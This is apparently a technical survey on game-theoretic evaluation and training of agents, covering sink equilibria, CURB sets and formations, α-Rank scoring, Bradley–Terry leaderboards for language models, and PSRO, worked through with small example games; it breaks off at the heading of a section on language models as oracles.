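The starting profile belongs to a sink exactly when the machine runs forever. An algorithm that could quickly recognise sinks in every such game could also quickly predict the behaviour of any computation with the same memory limit. The result also rules out efficient estimates of how often play visits a profile in the long run, because even a rough estimate would have to distinguish zero from a positive number. This long-run frequency is related to α-Rank's scores.

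Players may also need a very long time to reach a sink. Goemans and colleagues prove that some games contain profiles that are exponentially many best responses away from any sink. A system's long-run behavior can therefore be a poor guide to its first thousand updates. But in some games, players reach good outcomes long before reaching a sink. When delays in a routing game grow linearly with traffic, a modest number of random best responses brings the expected total delay to within a constant factor of the minimum, even though a pure equilibrium may still be exponentially many best responses away.

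### Finding CURB sets in two-player games

CURB sets involve infinitely many beliefs, so it is less obvious how to compute them. Benisch and colleagues showed that two-player games have a fast method, which relies on one basic test. Suppose the column player will use only policies in a set X, and we want to know whether a row policy s is a best response to some belief over X. We look for probabilities p_c, one for each column policy c in X, that satisfy these conditions:

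- p_c ≥ 0 for every c, and the probabilities add up to 1.
- Σ p_c u(s, c) ≥ Σ p_c u(s′, c) for every other row policy s′.

All these conditions are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear feasibility problem, solvable in polynomial time. Any solution is a belief that makes s a best response. If there is no solution, s is never a best response for a player who expects X.

The algorithm then grows a CURB set from one policy, the seed, by adding best responses, as we did for the three-policy game when we introduced CURB sets. It applies the test to all of one player's policies, then moves to the next player, and stops after a full round that adds no policies.

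With A as the seed, the tests give these results:

1. Against A, the column player earns 0 from a, 2 from b and −1 from c. Only b passes.
2. Against b, only B passes for the row player. The algorithm nevertheless keeps A, because the set must still contain the seed.
3. If the row player uses A with probability x and B with probability 1 − x, the column player earns 2(1 − x) from a, 2x from b and −1 from c. Policy a passes with any x up to 1/2, so it joins the set. Policy c would need −1 ≥ 2x, which is impossible.
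4. If the column player uses a with probability p and b with probability q, policy C would need −1 ≥ 2p and −1 ≥ 2q, so it fails. The last round adds nothing, and the algorithm returns {A,B} × {a,b}.

This takes fifteen feasibility tests. The set grown from a seed need not be minimal, since the seed may lie outside every minimal CURB set and produce a much larger set. Benisch and colleagues therefore give three search methods. In the table, n is the total number of policies of both players, n* is the number in the smallest CURB set, and L is the time for one feasibility test.

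| Goal | Method | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| All minimal CURB sets | Try each row policy as a seed, and discard any result that contains a smaller one | n³ × L |
| One minimal CURB set | Grow a set from a random seed, then try new seeds inside it | n³ × L |
| The smallest CURB set | Grow sets from all row policies together, always extending the smallest set so far | n* × n² × L |

Each method first checks for CURB sets with one policy per player, which are the strict equilibria. In the three-policy game, this quick check finds (C,c), and a search seeded with A or B then finds the other minimal set.

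Surprisingly, finding the smallest CURB set is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Every CURB set contains the support of an equilibrium, so one can find the smallest CURB set first and search for an equilibrium only there. Any superpolynomial growth in the running time then depends on the size of that set rather than the size of the whole game. Benisch and colleagues construct games in which this step removes almost all strategies, even though deleting dominated strategies removes none.

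The advantage is smaller in practice. The tests covered more than 1,000 random games with 20 to 100 policies, and games in which one player's payoff tends to be high when the other's is low. Most of the random games had a very small CURB set, often a single profile. Most of the games with opposed payoffs had only large CURB sets, and the methods for finding one set or the smallest set lost their speed advantage on them. On average, finding the smallest CURB set took about a hundred times as long as finding an equilibrium with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, even though Lemke–Howson has a longer worst-case running time. Preprocessing seems worthwhile mainly when the analyst has reason to expect a small set or wants the set itself.

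### More players and missing payoffs

With three or more players, the basic test is no longer linear if a player believes that the others choose independently. With three players, the probability of a pair of the others' policies is the product of two unknown probabilities, so the conditions are quadratic. Each further player raises the degree by one. The rest of the algorithm would work unchanged, but Benisch and colleagues had no fast way to run this test.

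In *Algorithms for Finding Approximate Formations in Games*, Jordan and Wellman (2010) avoid the products of probabilities by allowing beliefs in which the others' choices are correlated. The unknowns are now the probabilities of the others' joint policies, so every condition is linear again. With three players and ten policies each, one test has 100 unknowns. They use Harsanyi and Selten's term "formation" for a product set that contains all the best responses to such beliefs. Because there are more beliefs to cover, a minimal formation can be larger than the minimal CURB sets inside it. The algorithm is identical to one that Felix Brandt and colleagues published in 2009 for a differently defined concept.

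Formations are useful in simulated games because they preserve regret. If a profile lies inside a formation, the most a player can gain by deviating is the same in the game restricted to that formation as in the full game. An analyst can therefore drop the policies outside the formation and look for equilibria among those that remain.

The analyst must decide how to treat profiles that nobody has simulated. Assigning them a default payoff could make a policy look worse than it is and remove it by mistake. Jordan and Wellman instead assume that every payoff lies between known bounds. When they test a policy, they set its missing payoffs to the upper bound and those of its alternatives to the lower bound. A belief that justifies the policy under the true payoffs still justifies it under these assumptions, since the policy's payoff can only rise and the alternatives' payoffs can only fall. The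 algorithm therefore returns a set that is a formation under the true payoffs, although perhaps not a minimal one.

Suppose the analyst has not simulated the profile (C,a) in the three-policy game and knows only that payoffs lie between −1 and 2. Starting from A, the algorithm again adds b, B and a. When it tests C, it assumes that C earns 2 against a, which is as much as A earns. It therefore adds C, then c, the best response to C, and the set grows to all nine profiles. Once the analyst simulates (C,a) and finds payoffs of −1, the algorithm returns only the four profiles in {A,B} × {a,b}.

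Even with complete payoffs, the smallest formation may be too large to study. Jordan and Wellman therefore define a product set's regret as the most any player could gain by choosing from all its policies instead of only those in the set, under any belief over the others' policies in the set. A set is an ε-formation if its regret is at most ε. For each policy outside the set, a linear program finds the belief under which that policy most outperforms the best policy inside. The largest of these margins across all players is the set's regret.

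Finding the best set of a given size is harder, because adding a policy can make a set less stable. In the three-policy game, {C} × {c} has a regret of 0. If we add policy a for the column player, the row player may expect a, against which A earns 2 and C earns −1, so the regret rises to 3. Jordan and Wellman therefore use a heuristic search that starts with all sets that have one policy per player, adds one policy at a time and keeps a limited number of the most promising candidates. If it keeps only one candidate, it is a greedy search.

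They tested this on two-player games with ten policies per player, using 100 random games and 100 with opposed payoffs. About 58 per cent of the random games and 14 per cent of the others had a pure equilibrium, which has a regret of 0, so they removed these games. In the rest, sets that covered 9 of the 100 profiles had, on average, about three quarters of the regret of the best single profile. Both the greedy search and a search that kept 1,000 candidates improved on the single profile.

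A reduction of one quarter is modest, and these games were small enough to analyse whole. The experiments also used complete payoff tables, so they did not test the treatment of missing payoffs. That treatment is safe as long as the bounds hold, but loose bounds can leave the analyst with nearly the whole game. The regret calculation also gives a way to choose what to simulate next. In 2010, Jordan, Julian Schvartzman and Wellman published an exploration method that finds the set with the lowest regret among the policies simulated so far, then adds a policy that is a highly profitable deviation from it.

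## Ranking trained agents with α-Rank, 2019 to 2026

Sinks and formations narrow down where play may end, but they do not rank agents, and if a game has several sinks, play may end in any of them. Researchers who train game-playing agents usually need a ranking to decide which agent to release or train further. Most used Elo ratings, which give each agent one number and predict a match's result from the difference between the two agents' numbers. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices get the same rating, so Elo predicts that every match is even, although paper always beats rock.

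Nash equilibrium can represent such cycles, but *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to use a different concept: a game may have many equilibria, finding even one is hard in general games, and learning agents often fail to reach any. Nash averaging, an earlier rating method, avoids having to choose between equilibria by always using the one with the most evenly spread probabilities. However, *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) points out that this works only for two-player zero-sum games. α-Rank instead scores each joint policy by the share of time a simulated evolutionary process spends there.

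### Markov-Conley chains

α-Rank starts from the preference graph and draws an arrow whenever the player who moves earns at least as much as before, so a tie produces arrows in both directions. A Markov-Conley chain is a random walk on one sink of this graph. All strictly improving moves have the same probability, all moves between equal payoffs share a smaller one, and otherwise the walk stays where it is.

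Markov-Conley chains are named partly after Charles Conley, who studied where a process can end up if every step may contain a tiny error. Omidshafiei and colleagues connect his theory to the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which policies become more common when they earn more than average. A region of joint policies contains at least one Markov-Conley chain if it attracts all nearby starting points and no smaller region inside it could be an end state.

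The three-policy game has two of these chains, one for each sink. One is the four-profile cycle, where the walk spends a quarter of its time at each profile. The other is the single profile (C,c). Neither chain leads to the other, so this walk gives no way to compare them.

### From populations to scores

To connect the sinks, α-Rank adds noise in the form of a population model:

1. A population of m individuals stands behind each player, and everyone in it runs the same policy.
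2. Very rarely, one individual (a mutant) switches to another policy, picked at random.
3. Individuals in that population compare payoffs and copy each other. If the other individual's policy earns Δ more, the chance of copying it is 1/(1 + e^(−αΔ)).
4. The new policy either takes over the population or dies out before the next mutant appears.

The probability that the mutant takes over is

ρ(Δ) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)), with ρ(0) = 1/m.

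A negative Δ means that the new policy earns less. The probability of moving from one joint policy to another is ρ(Δ) divided by the number of single-player changes available, which is four in the three-policy game. Changes by two players at once have probability zero.

The parameter α, called the ranking intensity, controls how strongly payoffs affect a mutant's chance of taking over a population of size m. At α = 0, every mutant has the same chance, 1/m. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a mutant that earns 1 more than the current strategy takes over with a probability of 9.6 per cent, one that earns the same with 2 per cent, and one that earns 1 less with 0.07 per cent. As α grows, takeovers by mutants that earn less become almost impossible, and the walk approaches the Markov-Conley chains. A larger population makes takeovers less likely for mutants that earn the same or less.

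At any finite α, the walk can reach every joint policy from every other, so it has a single stationary distribution. This distribution gives the long-run share of time the walk spends at each joint policy, and these shares are the α-Rank scores. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α in increasingly large steps until the ranking stops changing. Whether a given α is large depends on the scale of the payoffs, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten.

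A policy can have a high α-Rank score without belonging in an equilibrium mixture. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, the three choices have equilibrium probabilities of 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. For large α, α-Rank gives each a score of 1/3, because each beats one other choice and loses to the other, and the size of the win no longer matters.

### Which sink wins in the three-policy game

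At every profile in the cycle, one player earns 2 and the other 0. The player with 0 can leave the cycle by accepting −1, a loss of 1. At (C,c), both players earn 1, so the cheapest way out costs 2. The cycle is therefore easier to leave, and the scores should move to (C,c) as α grows. The formula confirms this for m = 50:

| α | Four profiles of the cycle, total | (C,c) | Other four profiles, total |
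|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 0.01 | 61.1% | 15.6% | 23.4% |
| 0.05 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 90.0% | below 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 99.9% | below 0.1% |

For large α, the score of (C,c) divided by the total score of the cycle approaches e^((m−1)α)/8, which grows without limit.

The players average 1 in either sink, so (C,c) is no better for them than the cycle. The cycle ranks lower because its payoffs are uneven, which means that at every point in it one player gives up little by leaving.

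The ranking is also a poor guide to what a population will do soon. At α = 0.2, a walk that starts in the cycle needs more than a million mutants, on average, to reach (C,c). At α = 0.1 it needs about 17,000, but (C,c)'s score is only 90 per cent. The higher α makes the ranking more decisive, but the population takes longer to match it. Over any realistic period, where the agents start may matter more than their scores.

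The selection also depends on the type of noise. Rowland and colleagues describe two ways to keep the walk connected: a large finite α, or infinite α with a small perturbation. With infinite α, only the order of the payoffs matters. Suppose the perturbation gives every harmful move the same tiny probability, however large the loss. In the three-policy game, (C,c) and the four profiles of the cycle then get 20 per cent each, so the cycle gets 80 per cent in total. α-Rank's distribution is unique only once the analyst has chosen the noise, and in this game that choice determines which sink ranks first. This qualifies the claim by Omidshafiei and colleagues that α-Rank avoids the problem of choosing between equilibria because its distribution is unique.

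In the tie game, α-Rank with infinite α needs no extra perturbation, because ties already connect all four profiles. With m = 50, (T,L) and (B,R) get 49 per cent each, and the other two profiles get 1 per cent each. This is because the row player rarely switches between T and B, and the column player soon adjusts after a switch. So although α-Rank uses the graph in which the whole tie game is one sink, nearly all of the score goes to the two minimal prep sets.

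### The first tests

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to agents from well-known projects of the time:

| Game | Agents | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 7 versions of AlphaGo | The version with all components, 1.0 |
| Chess | 56 snapshots of AlphaZero during training | The final snapshot, 0.39; the next, 0.22 |
| Simulated soccer, two against two | 10 | Six agents shared the score; the best had 0.42 |
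| Kuhn poker, three players | 4 per player, 64 profiles | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker, four players | 4 per player, 256 profiles | 0.08 |
| Leduc poker, two players | 3 per player, 9 profiles | The two earliest policies, 1.0 |

The Go result is unsurprising because the versions formed no cycles and the complete version beat the rest. An earlier method gave a similar result, but it could show only three agents at a time and so needed 35 diagrams.

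In chess, a snapshot taken 86.4 per cent of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of several later ones. Omidshafiei and colleagues also compared the α-Rank scores with the most evenly spread Nash equilibrium at each stage of training. Both methods favoured the latest snapshots but disagreed about individual agents. Older snapshots sometimes regained a positive score as training continued.

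Soccer was a better test of the method's purpose because the agents formed many cycles. α-Rank gave the three highest scores to the agents that the original soccer study had identified as strongest, and it added three more that survived in the long run. Nash averaging was not available for poker with three and four players. The poker agents came from successive rounds of training against earlier opponents, and the profile in which everyone used the last round's agent ranked second with three players and fifth with four. These comparisons show that α-Rank gives plausible results, but the scores were not checked against a record of which agents people went on using.

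### How far the method scales

Computing the scores takes time that grows at most with the cube of the number of joint policies, so Omidshafiei and colleagues called the method tractable. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020), in *α^α-Rank*, objected that this measures the running time against the size of an enormous payoff table. With N players and k policies each, an analyst starts with a list of N × k policies and a simulator, but the walk has kᴺ states.

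Yang and colleagues conjecture that finding the top joint policy from such a list is NP-hard, which would mean that it has no fast method unless a large class of problems believed to be hard also has fast methods. They argue that the obvious method takes exponential time, but this does not prove that every method does. The result by Mirrokni and Skopalik described in the previous section is firmer evidence because it rules out fast estimates of long-run frequencies in some games with short descriptions.

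The α^α-Rank algorithm estimates α-Rank's distribution from random samples and starts with a small set of policies that it extends as needed. It never stores the full table of transitions, and it has been run on games with up to 2²⁵ joint policies, about 33 million. Its worst-case running time is no better than α-Rank's.

### When the payoffs are estimates

At infinite α, one wrong payoff comparison can create or remove a sink, as in the preference graph. In the auction simulated by Wellman and colleagues, a gap of only 0.1 between two estimated payoffs keeps "everyone bids 0.5" from being a second sink. If the true payoffs are in the opposite order, a large finite α would probably still give this profile little weight, because leaving it would lower a bidder's payoff only slightly, while leaving "everyone bids 0.3" lowers it by 7.3. A method that uses only the order of payoffs would treat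 the two profiles as equally hard to leave.

Rowland and colleagues calculated how many matches are enough to get every arrow right. Let |S| be the number of joint policies and K the number of players. Suppose that all payoffs lie between −M and M, and that any two policies of a player differ by at least Δ against every combination of the others' policies. Then the whole graph is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of matches for each joint policy exceeds

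8M²/Δ² × log(2|S|K/δ).

This comes to about 6,600 matches for each of the 100 pairings when two players have ten agents each, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the gaps between payoffs are at least 0.1, and the chance of error is 10 per cent. If the smallest gap is 0.01, each pairing needs a hundred times as many matches.

The bound for finite α is far too loose to use. With only nine joint policies, one of its factors exceeds 10¹⁹. In simulations of the soccer and poker games, around 1,000 matches per joint policy gave reasonably accurate scores.

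Analysts rarely know the gaps in advance, so Rowland and colleagues also designed a procedure that finds them as it goes, ResponseGraphUCB:

1. List every pair of joint policies that differ in one player's policy.
2. Choose a joint policy from a pair that is still undecided, and simulate one match.
3. Update the average payoffs and their confidence intervals.
4. Remove a pair from the list once the two intervals for the player who moves no longer overlap.
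5. Stop when the list is empty.

With suitable intervals, the resulting graph is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The procedure plays more matches when the payoffs being compared are close. If two payoffs are exactly equal, it may never stop, and no other procedure could guarantee an answer in finite time. This means an answer can't be guaranteed for the tie game or the three-policy game. In the three-policy game, A and B give the row player the same payoff against c, which prevents the guarantee even though the tie does not affect either sink.

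The soccer game required 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions used up their budget of 100,000 matches without finishing. The versions that concentrated on one pair at a time did worse when set to require more certainty, because they used most of the matches on a few close pairs and guessed the rest. Looser confidence intervals cut the number of matches in simpler games to about a tenth while getting most arrows right.

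*Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) addresses this waste by choosing the match whose result is most likely to change the ranking. ResponseGraphUCB is designed to settle every comparison, including those that do not affect the scores. In the three-policy game, a method that chooses matches by their likely effect on the ranking would not need to keep comparing A and B against c.

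When no more matches can be played, an analyst can report a range for each score. Rowland and colleagues find the smallest and largest scores that payoff tables within the confidence intervals could give. A profile's score is its long-run share of time, which equals 1 divided by the average time between visits. This makes finding the range a shortest-path problem with random steps, for which standard algorithms exist.

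Running more matches does not resolve uncertainty about what the players want. Pieroth and Bichler (2022), in *α-Rank-Collections*, consider cases where the analyst knows only how likely different payoffs are. In school choice, for example, families rank schools but do not report how strongly they prefer one to another. Pieroth and Bichler treat such a case as a collection of possible games, apply α-Rank to each, and weight the results by the games' probabilities.

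In their Hawk-Dove example, two players compete for a resource, and each can fight (Hawk) or give way (Dove). A player who values the resource at 4 and a lost fight at −2 does better with Hawk whatever the other does. If the values are 2 and −4, Hawk is better only against Dove. Each player is equally likely to be of either type, independently of the other. If both are of the first type, α-Rank gives the whole score to Hawk against Hawk. If both are of the second, it divides the score equally between the two profiles with one Hawk and one Dove. If the types differ, the player of the first type fights and the other gives way. Overall, both fight with probability 1/4, and each profile with one Hawk and one Dove has probability 3/8.

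If we averaged the payoffs first, a player facing a Hawk would be indifferent, and infinite α would give each of these three profiles 1/3, a tie that describes neither type of player. Pieroth and Bichler also prove that, for finite α, the scores change smoothly with small changes in the payoffs. The sudden reversals therefore occur only at infinite α, although a large finite α can still produce very steep changes.

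### Copies and near-copies

Developers often enter several versions of the same agent, so a ranking should not depend on how many they enter. Omidshafiei and colleagues criticize Elo because an agent's rating rises if someone adds copies of a weaker agent.

α-Rank has the same flaw. Take rock-paper-scissors with a single population and infinite α, where each choice gets 1/3, and add an exact copy of Rock. The population now leaves Scissors twice as quickly as it leaves Paper, since two policies beat Scissors and only one beats Paper, and both versions of Rock lead on to Paper. With the copy, Paper gets 40 per cent, Scissors 20 per cent and each Rock 20 per cent. Paper has moved from a tie to first place although no agent has changed.

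Adding copies of a policy can also change each sink's share. In the three-policy game with infinite α and equally likely harmful moves, (C,c) had 20 per cent. If the row player has k identical versions of C, the profiles pairing them with c have a combined share of k/(k + 4), which is half for four versions and 80 per cent for sixteen. With a large finite α, these profiles together still have nearly the whole total, divided among them.

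A near-copy can distort the scores more. The policy C′ ties with C for the row player, so play can drift from (C,c) into the cycle without any loss of payoff. At large α and m = 50, the drift from C to C′ takes about 250 mutants on average, while leaving the cycle still requires a payoff loss of 1 and becomes rarer as α grows. The scores therefore move almost entirely from (C,c) to the cycle. This would happen even if C′ earned 0.01 less than C, because a loss of 0.01 is still much smaller than a loss of 1.

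Equilibrium ratings can avoid the problem with exact copies. In rock-paper-scissors with two Rocks, the equilibrium still plays Rock a third of the time in total, so every choice earns 0 against it, as before. Nash averaging uses this property, but only in two-player zero-sum games. In 2025, Luke Marris and colleagues introduced deviation ratings, which extend it to games with any number of players and any payoffs. Deviation ratings use coarse correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over joint policies from which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to a single policy. The method chooses an equilibrium that makes the largest gain from committing to a policy as low as possible, then the next largest, and so on. A policy's rating is its gain under that equilibrium, which is never positive.

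In the three-policy game, this equilibrium puts half the probability on (C,c) and divides the other half evenly over the cycle. Each player earns 1 on average but would earn 0 by committing to any single policy, so all six policies have a rating of −1. Adding C′ reverses α-Rank's result but changes none of these ratings, and C′ gets −1 too. However, the ratings do not distinguish between the policies, and they assume that something coordinates the players' choices.

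### Leaderboards for language models

The best-known leaderboards for language models, Chatbot Arena and Kaggle's Game Arena, use Bradley–Terry models rather than either approach. Chatbot Arena collects people's preferences between pairs of answers, and Game Arena has language models play games against each other. A Bradley–Terry model gives each agent i a strength γᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). Like Elo, it assumes that one number can describe an agent's strength.

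*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Game Arena ranks 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models played 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a team word game. Each game counts equally in the overall rating, regardless of its number of matches. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, 63 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Marc Lanctot, who co-created α-Rank, also worked on this leaderboard.

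The simpler model reduces the number of matches needed for evaluation, because a match between two agents also helps show how each compares with the rest. Game Arena's scheduler stops arranging matches between two models as it becomes clear which is stronger. This took 61.7 per cent fewer matches than playing every scheduled pair up to its limit, although the figure somewhat overstates the reduction in the two team games. When Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on a complete chess tournament between 18 models, it produced almost the same ranking using 1,462 of the 6,120 matches.

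Cycles and duplicate agents still distort such a rating. In rock-paper-scissors with two Rocks, a Bradley–Terry fit to an equal number of matches per pair puts Paper about 92 Elo points above each Rock and 183 above Scissors. The fit therefore predicts that Paper beats Scissors 74 per cent of the time, when Paper always loses. If the agents form cycles, the ratings also depend on which matches are played.

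It is less clear how much this distorts the actual leaderboard. Plomecka and colleagues list as limitations that they assume each model has a single strength and that they weight games equally even though some may test the same skills. They found broadly similar rankings under six other ways of combining the results. But models with similar overall ratings can be good at different games. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than 4 points apart, yet Opus 5 won their match-ups in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker by 118 to 82.

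## Training new policies until the set is closed, 2017 to 2026

Leaderboards and α-Rank compare only the policies in their tables, so they cannot show whether a policy outside the table would beat every policy in it. To search for such a policy, developers estimate how opponents would mix the policies found so far, train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, and add it to the table. They repeat this until training produces nothing better.

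### Double oracle and PSRO

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced this loop in 2003 as the double oracle algorithm, for games with two players. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response. Each player starts with one policy, and the loop then runs as follows:

1. Fill in the payoff table for every combination of the policies found so far.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of this meta-game.
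3. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, searching all the policies of the full game.
4. Stop if neither player would gain by switching to its best response. Otherwise, add the new policies and return to step 1.

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) turned this into policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Their oracle trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, so it only approximates a best response. Step 2 can use any rule, which they call a meta-solver, that assigns probabilities to the existing policies. If the meta-solver puts all the weight on the newest policy, PSRO becomes repeated best response. If it weights all earlier policies equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play, a learning method from 1951.

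If the equilibrium and best responses are exact when the loop stops, the final mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the full game. No player can gain by switching to another policy in the table, because the mixture is an equilibrium of the meta-game. Step 4 has also shown that no policy outside the table does better. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the loop must eventually stop in a finite game, since every round that continues adds at least one new policy.

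### Closed against one mixture

This result covers only one mixture for each player, whereas a CURB set contains the best responses to every mixture over it. Suppose a run in the three-policy game starts with A for the row player and c for the column player. The best responses are C and b, so the meta-game becomes {A,C} × {b,c}, which has strict equilibria at (A,b) and (C,c). If the meta-solver returns (C,c), the loop stops. But {A,C} × {b,c} is not a CURB set, because the row player's best response to b is B. By Jordan and Wellman's measure, the set has a regret of 2, although neither player has any regret at (C,c). If the meta-solver returns (A,b) instead, the loop adds B. It can then add the column player's policy a and end with the whole game.

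A run that starts at (C,c) stops in its first round, because C and c are the only best responses to each other. This is a strict equilibrium, but the run never adds A, B, a or b, so it misses the other stable set. A run that starts at (A,a) adds b, then B, and stops with {A,B} × {a,b}. A loop that adds only best responses can't leave a CURB set it starts in, whichever meta-solver it uses, so a developer who wants to find several stable sets has to start runs from several places.

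Lanctot and colleagues had a related concern, that best responses to one equilibrium may do badly against opponents who play differently, so they give every policy in the table some minimum probability in the mixture. This can help once the table contains varied policies, but not in a run that starts at (C,c), where there is no other policy to mix in.

In a game of laser tag, agents that had trained independently earned less reward with partners from other training runs than with the partners they had trained with. The loss was 34.2 per cent on the smallest of three maps and 71.7 per cent on the largest. Agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO lost 5.5 and 15.0 per cent.

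### A game in which training stops too early

To avoid computing Nash equilibria in games with many players or without strictly opposed interests, Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, tried α-Rank as the meta-solver. They found that it does not combine well with ordinary best responses, and gave a five-policy game as a counterexample. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so one growing set of policies can serve both players. The table gives the row player's payoffs, with numbers in place of their symbols:

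| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| D | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats every other policy, though only by a little, so it is the only sink and α-Rank would give it the whole score in the full game. Training that starts from C alone goes as follows:

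1. The best response to C is D, which earns 10.
2. D beats C, so α-Rank puts all the weight on D. The best response is A, which earns 10.
3. A beats both C and D, so it gets all the weight. The best response is B, which again earns 10.
4. The four policies now form cycles, and α-Rank gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Against this mixture C earns 38.7, mostly from its win of 100 against B, while X earns 0.1.

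C is already in the table, so training stops at {A,B,C,D} and never finds X. Muller and colleagues give slightly different scores in step 4, but these lead to the same best response. They show that training also misses X if each player has its own set of policies.

The stopping rule fails here because α-Rank's mixture is not an equilibrium of the meta-game. One of the policies in the table earns far more against the mixture than the mixture earns against itself, so the rule does not detect the smaller gain available from X. With a Nash meta-solver, the first three rounds would be the same, but the fourth would produce a mixture of A, B and C with probabilities 100/111, 1/111 and 10/111. Against this mixture, A, B and C each earn 0, D earns less and X earns 0.1, so the loop would add X. X's higher payoff also shows that {A,B,C,D} is not a CURB set.

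### Preference-based best responses

Muller and colleagues kept α-Rank and changed the oracle. Their preference-based best response ignores the size of each win. If α-Rank gives the existing policies s₁, s₂, … the scores π₁, π₂, …, a candidate σ is worth

Σᵢ πᵢ × [1 if σ beats sᵢ, otherwise 0].

In step 4, A is worth 0.3, B and C 0.4 each, D 0.2 and X 1. The oracle therefore adds X, which receives the entire α-Rank score. X could enter earlier, because in each of the first three rounds it ties with the policy that ordinary best responses would add.

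If each player has its own set of policies, the oracle counts the profiles at which a new policy would raise that player's payoff, weighted by their α-Rank scores. It does this separately for each sink of the meta-game and can add one policy per player for each. Muller and colleagues prove the following about where training ends:

- With one set of policies for both players of a symmetric game, training always reaches the game's sink. It finds at least a cycle within the sink, but may not find all of it.
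- With separate sets, training finds at least a cycle of a sink if it ever reaches a member of that sink. Otherwise, it may stop without reaching any sink.
- If the oracle may return only new policies with a positive score, training finds at least one complete sink.

The second case can fail when the route to a sink passes through a policy that scores lower than one already in the table. The oracle keeps returning the existing policy, so training stops. Allowing only new policies prevents this, but the guarantee still covers only one sink. In the three-policy game, a run from (C,c) starts with a complete sink, so it stops there as before.

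Preference-based training searches for sinks of the preference graph, so it can add policies that an ordinary oracle never would. An example is the safe row policy D, which earned 0.5 in an earlier version of the three-policy game. Once training has found the four-profile cycle, D scores 1/2 while A and B score 1/4 each, so the preference-based oracle adds D.

The new oracle is also harder to build, because standard reinforcement learning maximises average payoff rather than the share of opponents beaten. Maximising one also maximises the other in symmetric two-player games where every match is a win or a loss, but not in the five-policy game.

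### Poker and simulated soccer

Muller and colleagues first compared the two oracles on random games small enough for exact calculation. The largest had five players with 30 policies each, or more than 24 million profiles. The preference-based oracle consistently found more of the sinks than the ordinary one did.

The poker experiments used ordinary best responses, so they tested α-Rank as a meta-solver but not the new oracle. Each payoff was estimated from 100 simulated games, and performance was measured by NashConv, the sum of all players' regrets. In two-player Kuhn poker, NashConv approached zero about as fast with α-Rank as with an exact Nash solver, and more slowly with equal weights. An exact Nash solver was impractical with three to five players. In those games, α-Rank performed about as well as an approximate solver in Kuhn poker, and it reduced NashConv fastest in three-player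 Leduc poker. These results are encouraging for a method not designed to find Nash equilibria, but they do not show that training found every sink.

Muller and colleagues trained 32 agents at once to play simulated soccer. After every billion learning steps, they added the best three to the table. In three-against-three matches, the eight best agents trained with α-Rank did clearly better than the eight best trained with equal weights. Half of the training was ordinary self-play, and Muller and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

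### Ties, diversity and correlated play

Tied best responses can change both the final set and how long a run takes to reach it. In the tie game, a run that starts at (T,L) stops immediately under the rule in step 4, because neither player can gain. This leaves {T} × {L}, a minimal prep set. Some implementations instead stop only when the oracle returns nothing new, so the oracle may return B, which is as good as T. If the meta-solver then selects B, the column player's best response is R, and the set grows to the whole game, which is the only CURB set. Preference-based responses count only strict improvements, so they never add B.

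Zhang and Sandholm describe a game in which ties between best responses affect the running time. Two players each choose a number by writing k binary digits, and the higher number wins, so every higher number is a best response to a lower one. If the oracle returns the highest possible number, the loop finishes almost at once, but if it always goes up by 1, the loop can need about 2ᵏ rounds, or more than a million for 20 digits. If a win by exactly 1 scores double, the ties disappear and the oracle has to go up by 1 each time. Zhang and Sandholm note that, in practice, the loop usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds.

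Some variants of PSRO try to make the policies more diverse. In 2019 David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed rectified Nash, which trains policies only against opponents they already do well against, so that each develops its own strengths. When Muller and colleagues tried it in two-player Kuhn poker, training stalled far from equilibrium, with only five different policies in total. The first player could beat only the second player's random starting policy, so it trained the same response to that policy in every round, and the second player soon had nothing new to respond to. Rectified Nash was meant for symmetric games, which Kuhn poker is not, but the example shows that a rule intended to produce diversity can stop the training loop from finding new policies.

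Luke Marris and colleagues changed the meta-solver instead. Their 2021 method, JPSRO, uses correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends a policy to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. Linear programming can find such an equilibrium in a payoff table with any number of players. In the version of Shapley's game used earlier to compare sinks with CURB sets, the Nash equilibrium that mixes all three policies evenly gives each player an expected payoff of −2/3. Choosing each of the six profiles in the sink with equal probability is a correlated equilibrium that gives each player 1/2. When JPSRO stops with exact best responses, the result is a correlated equilibrium of the full game, but as with Nash, this stability result applies to only one distribution.

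### Language models as oracles

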